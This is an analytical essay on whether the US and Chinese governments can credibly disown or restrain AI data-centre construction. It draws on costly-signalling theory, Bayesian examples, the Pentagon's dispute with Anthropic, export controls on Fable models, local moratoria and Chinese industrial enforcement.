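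The test is not strict. The provincial clients may have been following a central instruction, and a single case cannot establish a general tendency. A bigger problem is that Jervis was describing sincere mistakes, whereas an investor whose project faces protests benefits from making the protesters look foreign. Lobbying could produce the same claims without any misperception. The House Energy and Commerce Committee may be a better example of real concern, although its members have political interests too. In June it asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign propaganda against data centres.

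Jervis also allowed that excessive suspicion can be reasonable if a government thinks wrongly trusting an enemy would be worse than risking an unnecessary arms race. This reasoning may justify precautions, but it does not make the suspicion more accurate.

Opposition to the American build-out can help Chinese analysts judge whether the state is driving it. Walker reports that officials in both parties have increasingly backed moratoriums on data centres, and mentions an estimate that opponents have delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. A government that put leading in AI above everything else would be unlikely to let residents hold up so much construction. Unless Washington starts overriding the opposition, these delays should lower Chinese analysts' estimate of the likelihood of a state drive, probably by more than another year of record spending should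 raise it.

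## Whether a government can credibly disown the build-out

Chinese officials would learn very little if the US government told them that American data centres were private business. The statement would be true of most of the data centres, but a government that was secretly directing the build-out would say the same thing. Political scientists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement so easy to make that honest and dishonest governments alike would make it. In Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

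A president who has promised voters technological dominance is also badly placed to deny any interest in the industry. Like the denial, the promise is weak evidence of intent, since politicians like to promise victory, and a rival shouldn't treat it as proof. But the president may find the promise to voters harder to abandon than the denial. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. However, voters who expect to win the AI race might well punish a leader who kept such a promise. Xi Jinping doesn't face voters, but foreign analysts read what he tells the Politburo about winning the advantage in AI.

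"This is private business" also combines a claim about the present with a promise about the future. Leases and accounts can support the claim that the government doesn't direct the companies. The commitment problem applies to the promise that no government will take over what the companies build and use it against a rival. Patell and Guest consider a similar promise, that the United States would not use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think diplomacy has some value, because officials who emphasise the same aims for years provide some evidence of what they want, and regular meetings help a government find out whether its rivals believe it. But they regard diplomacy as a supplement to signals that require some sacrifice.

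### Four ways to pay for a promise

A costly signal reassures because a government with hostile aims would lose too much by copying it. James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997, tying hands and sunk costs, and Kai Quek extended the list to four in 2021. The four kinds differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour. Patell and Guest do not propose using these signals to disown an industry, so the disavowals in the last column are only illustrations.

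| Signal | When the government pays | Standard example | Illustrative disavowal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would embarrass a leader who broke it | A law against state shareholdings in AI developers |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Publishing existing government contracts with AI companies |
| Instalment cost | In the future, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Giving up priority access to private compute |
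| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if it carries out a threat to fight | A deposit that it forfeits if it seizes a data centre |

A US ban on state shareholdings would have some credibility now, because officials have been discussing a stake in OpenAI and would be giving up something they may want. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but only publicly, which would give rivals some warning.

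If a government published its contracts, its armed forces would lose some secrecy, and rivals would learn from the contents as well as from the decision to publish. But rivals would learn nothing about the contracts it withheld, so a hostile government could publish only the innocuous ones.

If the government gave up priority access to compute, its agencies would have to wait behind commercial customers year after year. Strictly, this waiting is an instalment cost only if the government cannot cancel the arrangement. If a president could restore priority by signing an order, the waiting would end just when the military most wanted the compute.

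For the deposit, Patell and Guest suggest using compute. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids setting a date for returning the deposit, because a hostile government could wait until that date passed.

It is hard for a government to use chips to disown the build-out because companies own most of them. Ordering Amazon to move its chips abroad as a guarantee would show that the government controlled them. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave. This could reassure a rival about the models' behavior, but the industry would look less private if the government dictated the wording.

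### Why a hostile government can afford most signals

States A and B again each hold half of something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 by fighting now. This time A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and B will attack unless A reassures it. A restrained A would sacrifice up to 10 points for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive A would sacrifice up to 60, because it would avoid the same loss and could later take B's 50 points. The aggressive A can therefore match any sacrifice the restrained A is willing to make, so B learns nothing from it. For this reason, Patell and Guest find that sunk costs cannot separate the two kinds of government. Instalment costs fail too, since A bears them whether or not it uses its advantage.

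Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they depend on what A does. If A would lose more than 50 points by using its advantage, even an aggressive A does better to leave B alone. B can then rely on A's restraint without being able to tell which kind of government it faces.

The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain, which may be impossible. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer, and a bad reputation would matter less to a state that no longer needed partners. It might even take its deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time to stop the host from destroying the deposit. As the lead that A expects grows, B needs more reassurance, but any penalty provides less of it.

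A later government may also have different aims, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. OpenAI's lease at Piketon runs for 20 years, long enough for five presidential elections. Suppose each election had a 5 percent chance, an invented figure, of producing a government that would turn private compute against B. The chance of getting at least one such government over five elections would be about 23 percent, which is above the one-in-five threshold at which B had reason to attack, even if the government that made the promise was sincere. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so their aims may change less often, but no Chinese court or legislature could realistically hold a future leader to a promise made in 2026.

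### What Washington can make a company do

A government's claim to be separate from the build-out is also only as credible as the legal limits on its power over companies. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that, besides giving military orders priority, the Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and force a company to accept a contract. The government used this broader power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but its limits remain largely untested.

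The government's case under the Defense Production Act is weakest when it demands something a company doesn't sell. A model retrained to remove its safeguards would look like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for items they do not supply. But cloud companies already sell computing time, so by Rozenshtein's reasoning the government would have a better legal case for taking over a data centre's capacity than for demanding a different model. That would give a rival more reason to worry about the build-out. The Act was due to expire in September 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported a plan in October to use it to raise fuel production.

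The Pentagon came close to testing these powers on Anthropic. It had originally accepted a contract with the company that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not agree by that Friday.

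Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat and instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, though it would keep serving the military during a six-month transition. Hegseth also went further than Trump's ban on federal use of Claude, ordering that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply Anthropic with compute, so the order could have threatened the company's whole business.

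Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic's challenges produced opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not suggest that it genuinely feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

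On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree to do so. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but the company can still sell to everyone else.

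### The Fable export controls

The government acted much faster against Anthropic's newest models. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, to use either one. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

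According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The department exempted some trusted Mythos users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

The legal basis for the controls was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that remote use of software was not an export, and that a bill before Congress would have given it authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. During that time, a letter to one company had taken a commercial product off the market worldwide. A law against state shareholdings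 would not have prevented any of this.

Stopping a product is different from directing what a company builds, and Washington's stated concern was cyberattacks. Anthropic's commitments when the controls ended are more direct evidence on whether the state is separate from the industry. The company promised the government early access to new models, staff to help its evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

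Anthropic says some of these commitments continue earlier cooperation, and safety testing isn't a military use. Still, a Chinese analyst would see a company reserving compute for the government less than three weeks after the government shut down its best product. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. If Washington said it had no special access to private compute, Beijing could cite Anthropic's announcement in reply.

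### What Chinese companies owe the state

Chinese law imposes broader duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state-security agencies. The mobilisation law of 2010 lets the state requisition property in an emergency. Lin accepts that Beijing has "the legal architecture to compel its firms to do its bidding", but thinks Washington has inferred too much from it. These laws don't show how often officials use their powers, or that those powers explain why Alibaba is building data centres.

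In 2018, Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from a Chinese law firm arguing that Chinese law did not oblige the company to put backdoors in its equipment. The legal scholar Donald Clarke objected that the wording of the statutes mattered less than whether a Chinese company could in practice refuse the state. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

American law can also force companies to help the state. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid legal order must hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. The countries differ more in what happens when a company refuses. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York declined to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won one of its two cases and stayed in business. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have taken its own defence ministry to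 court, and what happened to Ant Group would probably discourage executives from trying.

If a Chinese court publicly ruled that an AI company could reject a military demand, and the company then kept its licences and state customers, that could be better evidence of its separation from the state than any official statement. Such a case is very unlikely. Beijing could also stage one, but repeated rulings would be more convincing because they would limit what its own agencies could demand.

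### What a company's refusal proves

Anthropic's refusal was also a costly signal, though it came from the company rather than its government. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business shortly before a planned stock-market listing. It is hard to believe that anyone would stage a dispute at that price, so the episode is strong evidence that a leading American developer could say no to the Pentagon in February 2026.

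But Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of Claude would give a Chinese general little reason to think the company would stay out of a war with China. The two uses were surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic considered such weapons too unreliable for now, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He also supported foreign intelligence work, noted that the military already used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

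As with Google and Maven, the Pentagon had other suppliers. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work by late February, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. Anthropic still wanted the government as a customer, and by September it was offering agencies a newer version of Fable, as FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported. The dispute was about the terms for using a model, so it is weak evidence of whether the owners of data centres would resist a demand for their machines.

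The punishment may also discourage later refusals. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other executives agree, they may comply quietly, and outsiders will find it harder to tell willing partners from frightened ones. Outsiders already have this problem in China, where companies have good reason to keep their objections private.

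### How much belief is enough

A government may not need to convince its rival completely. Patell and Guest think a rival is more likely to be unsure of both America's lead and its intentions, in which case modest evidence may be enough to hold the rival back.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A will gain a decisive advantage, and the same chance that A would then use it against B. The combined chance is 25 percent, above the 20 percent threshold at which B would attack. A then does something that a restrained government would be twice as likely to do as an aggressive one. By Bayes' rule, B's estimate that A would use the advantage falls from 50 to 33 percent, and the combined chance falls to 17 percent. B no longer has reason to attack, though it still thinks A could well be hostile. If B had been certain that A would gain the advantage, the same evidence would have left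 the combined chance at 33 percent, still above the threshold.

Patell and Guest would therefore combine several modest measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, report more fully to Congress on secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They concede that some of these could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

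Small pieces of bad news matter just as much. An event twice as likely under an aggressive government as under a non-aggressive one would return B's estimate to 25 percent. A disavowal would therefore need some protection from what the government does later, such as issuing another sudden order to an AI company or giving a triumphant speech about winning.

Modest evidence is also much less likely to prevent responses short of war. In the earlier example, a deniable cyberattack was worth trying if B saw more than a 2 percent chance of the worst outcome, so B would still attempt it after lowering its estimate to 17 percent. To bring that estimate from 25 percent to below 2, A would need evidence at least 24 times as likely to come from a restrained government as from an aggressive one. None of the disavowals in the table is likely to be that convincing. A government that disowned the build-out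 might therefore make a preventive war less likely but still face sabotage, spying and export controls.

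## Whether a government can restrain the build-out

A government that cannot reassure its rival with words could try building less. It would need the legal power to slow private construction and the political will to use it, and its rival would need to be able to see the slowdown. In 2026 the American officials with both the power and the will were mostly in state and local government, while the White House wanted more data centres. China's central government has more power over construction than any of them, but has used it mainly to influence where companies build and on what terms.

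### What American states and towns have stopped

Apart from its largely untested emergency powers, the federal government has no general authority to stop a company from building a data centre on its own land. States, counties and towns often can, because a data centre needs zoning approval, water and usually an air permit for its generators. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures were temporary, to give officials time to write standards.

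On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that it applies to those that need more than 50 megawatts. OpenAI's lease at Piketon is 160 times that size. Hochul gave electricity bills and natural resources as reasons. *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the pause lasts up to a year, and that technology companies say such measures cede ground to China. New York gave up relatively little, because the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

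Texas matters much more because it has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. In November 2025 its governor, Greg Abbott, called the state "the epicenter of AI development" and said America had to stay at the forefront. Ten months later he told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centres until developers had completed electricity and water audits. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop all new permits until the legislature passed laws to protect residents. Neither policy stops sites that already have permits.

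Some towns want the data centres. In October, the city council of Umatilla, Oregon, declared a state of emergency over the tax revenue it might lose because Governor Tina Kotek had paused data-centre permits. Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that the town has more than 20 projects in operation or development, about a fifth of the state's industry, and has authorised its manager to seek a remedy in court. Chinese provinces compete for data centres for much the same reason, but they cannot expect a court to overrule the central government.

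The midterm elections of 3 November showed that the political will was broad. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states. More than half of the 41 measures were in Ohio, where four towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five others banned all data centres. Groups funded by the AI industry had spent millions on the elections, with little success.

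*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 12 of 34 newly elected governors and 61 of 393 newly elected members of Congress support a data centre ban or moratorium. Incoming governors in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico have called for pauses or conditional restrictions. Governors can break these campaign promises or may lack the authority to keep them. Congress is much less likely to act. Democrats will control both chambers, but the 61 members are far short of a majority, many of them may favour only local bans, and President Trump could veto a national one.

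The results also weaken the earlier suggestion that American voters would punish a president for holding back in the AI race. In a poll last August that Bickerton cites, 57 percent of Texan voters opposed a data centre in their own community. But a voter can oppose a data centre nearby and still want America to lead in AI with data centres built elsewhere.

### What the companies offered in return

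Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, to reduce their power use when demand is high, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials. It will also publish its construction plans and the terms agreed for each site, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI wants some of these commitments to become law for all AI companies.

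None of them requires OpenAI to build less. The next day its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had to keep "investing to meet customer demand", and Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) took this to mean that expansion would continue. If residents mainly object to higher bills and secret deals, a company that pays its own costs and publishes its plans may win them over. The local limits would then have raised the cost of data centres without greatly reducing their number. But foreign analysts would benefit from being able to read plans that officials had previously agreed to keep secret.

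### Where Washington pushes back

Local delays are evidence against a state drive for dominance only as long as Washington tolerates them, and in a few places it has begun to oppose them. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups sued Elon Musk's xAI. They accuse it of powering a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi with dozens of unpermitted gas turbines. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and asked the court to dismiss it. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that the department called the data centre "critical to the economy" and to the military.

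In September the government went further and told the judge that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to close a power plant needed for AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations" (quoted in Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*). In October it asked for a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

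An analyst in Beijing could reasonably treat these filings as better evidence than most speeches, because the government was trying to change what happened to a particular site. But the lawyers' incentive to exaggerate a data centre's military value to win the case could also explain the filings, as could Musk's position as the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign. The filings still show that officials will call a private data centre a military asset when it suits them.

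The federal government can also offer land where local zoning has less force. In June the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on public land by amending an existing right-of-way, without a new environmental review. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026) questions whether this was legal, though Groetzinger writes for a conservation group. A company on federal land may still need state permits, as SB Energy found at Piketon.

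A dispute in Michigan could be a stricter test. According to Ruddock, residents of Ypsilanti Township are fighting a data centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. If a township could stop a weapons laboratory's project, a rival would learn more about the limits on Washington's power than from dozens of votes against commercial sites.

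### Slowing the models instead of the buildings

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were worried about AI systems speeding up the creation of their successors, not about the scale of construction.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading developers, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping the rules to suit itself.

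Companies could keep building data centres throughout such a wait. Epoch AI's measurements show the compute added each quarter doubling every nine months. At that pace, the world would add about 26 percent more compute during a 90-day wait than in the 90 days before it. A foreign analyst watching from above would see construction speed up, even though the most important work inside had stopped. The wait might reduce the danger of AI considerably, but a rival could not confirm that it was happening without access to the developer's machines or evaluators it trusted.

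The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, commits them to less. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later. None of these terms limits construction. Trump signed the Accord the same day he said the AI contest would have no second place, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

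Companies also take a legal risk if they slow down together. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's call for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

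The suit may fail, since several executives can support the same policy without agreeing to anything. An agreement to build fewer data centres would be much harder to defend legally. If cloud providers jointly limited their capacity, customers would probably pay more for compute, and preventing such arrangements is the main purpose of antitrust law. American companies therefore cannot safely organise a construction limit themselves, even if they all want one. They need the government to impose or permit it, which would give the government a larger role in the build-out.

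### What Beijing can stop, and what provinces do about it

Large data centres in China need official approval and a connection to a state-owned grid, so the central government can hold one up in several ways. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the NDRC had tightened the rules for data centres planned after 20 March that year. To avoid waste, developers had to show an electricity contract and a minimum rate of use, and local governments could no longer take part in small projects. China's AI computing capacity kept growing rapidly afterwards, so the rules may have screened out bad projects but did not restrain overall growth.

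The campaign against ruinous competition is a weaker form of restraint because it targets prices and affects construction only indirectly. It has not worked very well on AI prices either. DeepSeek announced its permanent 75 percent price cut about a year after the campaign began. Lin thinks a state that tries to suppress this competition while benefiting from it is improvising a strategy more than executing one.

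On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The State Council had already listed an AI law for drafting in 2023, so the announcement is partly a promise to catch up with an older timetable. Such standards would affect how companies train and release models, but not necessarily how many data centres anyone builds. The NDRC is also promoting a large expansion of computing networks, and Beijing has shown little desire to slow construction overall.

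Even if China's central government wanted to restrain the build-out, the provinces might not cooperate. In 2004 a private company, Tieben, needed the central government's consent to build a steelworks. Officials in Jiangsu helped it start without that consent by splitting the steelworks into 22 smaller projects. The central government found out and stopped the work, and police arrested the company's chairman. Such conflicts can last for years, as one over coal power did. The central government let provinces approve coal plants from late 2014, and they approved many. In early 2017 it ordered a halt to about a hundred of them. The following year the research group CoalSwarm found from satellite images that builders had quietly resumed work at many of the suspended sites.

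China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because a bitcoin mine, like an AI data centre, is a building full of specialised chips that uses a lot of electricity. Officials in Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and elsewhere closed mines within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of the world's mining at about 46 percent in April 2021 and zero in July. By September the share was back to about 22 percent. The Centre thinks many miners had carried on secretly behind foreign internet addresses.

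These cases suggest that Beijing can close individual sites quickly but struggles to keep a whole industry small when provinces profit from it. Large AI data centres would be harder to hide than bitcoin mines, which can fit in a warehouse or a shipping container. The coal plants show that satellites can detect disobedience. But an American analyst who saw construction continue after a Chinese promise to stop would have to work out whether Beijing had lied or a province had disobeyed.

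The measures in the two countries can be compared by whether they touch construction or only the models.

| Measure | Force | Effect on construction | Effect on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American state and local moratoria | Binding | Stop new sites | None |
| OpenAI's November commitments | Voluntary | Change who pays and what it publishes | None |
| Employees' letter | A request | None | Would slow automated AI development |
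| Amodei's plan | A proposed law | None | Would block or delay some training and some uses of new models |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | Adds safety teams and auditors |
| Antitrust suit | Undecided | Could deter joint limits | Could deter a joint slowdown |
| NDRC's 2025 approval rules | Binding | Screen new sites | None |
| China's campaign against ruinous competition | Official pressure | Indirect at most | Discourages price cuts |
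| China's planned AI law | Not yet passed | None announced | Would set safety standards |

Outsiders can observe construction fairly well, but only the American moratoria and the Chinese approval rules apply to it directly. Most of the other measures concern work that outsiders can hardly see.

### Why restraint can weaken a disavowal

If Washington ordered every hyperscaler to stop building for a year, satellite images would show that work had stopped. Beijing would also learn that a president could make Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta do something very expensive against their will. Washington could then hardly keep claiming that the data centres had nothing to do with the government. Beijing would face the same problem if it stopped Alibaba and ByteDance.

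A government that can stop a company's work cannot necessarily direct it, however. The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's Fable model off the market, but the Pentagon could not make the same company give up two safeguards. Taking over existing compute is somewhere between these cases, because the company would have to stop serving some customers and serve the military instead, but would not have to invent anything. A rival that sees the government impose a halt should therefore think it more likely, but not certain, that the government controls the companies.

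Restraint has another effect that a disavowal lacks, which is that it can leave less compute to take over. The two states from the earlier examples can show how these effects combine. B will attack if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that A will gain a decisive advantage and use it against B. For that to happen, A's compute has to produce such an advantage, A's government has to be able to take over the compute, and it has to be willing to use it. B starts by putting each chance at 60 percent. (All the figures are invented, and each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold.)

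| What happens in A | Compute gives a decisive advantage | Government can take it over | Government would use it against B | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building continues | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |
| The government orders a halt | 30% | 95% | 60% | 17% |
| The government orders a halt, but companies build abroad | 60% | 95% | 60% | 34% |
| Courts enforce a general law that limits building | 30% | 65% | 60% | 12% |

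An ordered halt makes B more certain that A's government controls the industry, but it also makes B safer because the compute is less likely to give A a decisive advantage. If companies build elsewhere instead, B has learned about the government's control but is no safer, which is worse than no halt. A government that wants to reassure its rival should therefore avoid symbolic restraint. The example leaves out one possible benefit, since B might also conclude that a government willing to halt its own industry has less hostile aims. It also assumes that the halt halves the chance of a decisive advantage, which a pause of a few months probably would not do.

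### General laws and local reasons

The last row of the table depends on the difference between enforcing a general law and giving a company orders. A court that enforces a pollution law against a data centre would also enforce it against a cement works, and the company can appeal. Such a limit shows that the country has working laws, but it doesn't show that the government runs the AI industry.

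American practice is less tidy than this. Hochul acted by executive order, and Abbott told an agency to stop issuing permits. Both could change their minds quickly, although companies and towns can challenge them in court. The xAI case is more troubling, because the Justice Department argues that enforcing federal law is ultimately up to the executive branch. If the courts agreed that the executive branch could end private suits like this one, a president could exempt favoured data centres from a general law. A rival would then have to treat the law as something closer to a command. If the judge rejected the argument and enforced the law against xAI, that would be good evidence for the reply.

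Another reply is that limits restrain the build-out whatever the motive behind them. A data centre that Ohio voters have stopped cannot be used to train a military model, even though the voters were thinking about water and electricity bills. The reply is correct, but because the limits come from officials Washington does not control, they also support Washington's claim that it does not direct the build-out.

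But for the same reason, Washington cannot offer these limits to Beijing. A president could not promise that Texas would keep its permit freeze, and Hinojosa plans to end hers once the legislature passes the laws she wants. Beijing could promise more on its provinces' behalf, though their record would make the promise doubtful, and keeping it would reveal a great deal of central control. So a government has the most trouble negotiating with the limits that best show its separation from its industry.

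### Building that moves abroad

Companies that cannot build in one place will look for another. A freeze in Texas may only move a data centre to Wyoming, where Google announced a $17 billion project two days after the election. After China banned bitcoin mining, much of the business moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. AI companies could relocate on a larger scale, and Stargate already has a campus under way in Abu Dhabi.

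Washington has clearer legal power over some of those foreign sites than over a data centre in Texas. Advanced American chips need an export licence to go to the United Arab Emirates, so the Commerce Department can stop a campus there by refusing the licence. Beijing has less power over Chinese companies' foreign sites when someone else owns the chips and buildings. American rules can affect those sites too. Alibaba warned in November that it might lower its targets, which shows how much a Chinese company's plans can depend on other governments.

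Foreign construction also makes restraint harder to measure. Companies can avoid a limit on the chips inside a country by building elsewhere. They can avoid a limit on the chips they own by renting from a foreign owner, much as Meta rents its Louisiana site from funds that own most of it. A limit on everything a company owns or rents anywhere would cover both cases, but checking compliance would require contracts as well as photographs.

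### Limits that both sides could check

If both countries accept matched limits on compute that each can check, it matters much less whether the other wants the compute for profit or for dominance. The governments would still need enough control over their companies to make them comply, so neither could keep saying that the build-out was a purely private matter. They could still claim that they regulate the industry without directing it.

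The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and binds both the United States and China, is a good precedent for that claim. Under it, governments declare certain civilian chemical plants and let international inspectors visit them. Inspectors have made thousands of these visits, often to private factories, and people don't take them as evidence that a private chemical company is part of its country's army.

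Agreeing on the level of the limits would be much harder. A freeze would leave China with roughly a seventh of the American total. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, Japan accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage in battleships and similar large warships, and by 1934 it resented even that ratio enough to announce it would leave the treaty. An equal ceiling would suit China better, but it would require America either to stop while China caught up or to shut down data centres that companies have already paid for.

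Compliance would also be difficult to verify. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of chip smuggling into China are more than a million H100-equivalents apart, so neither side could verify a small cut from outside. Inspectors could count the chips in declared buildings, but they would still have to search for undeclared buildings. Chips also carry no traces of their past work, whereas a chemical inspector can find traces of a banned substance in a sample. A workable agreement would therefore have to limit how much compute each country has rather than how the country uses it.
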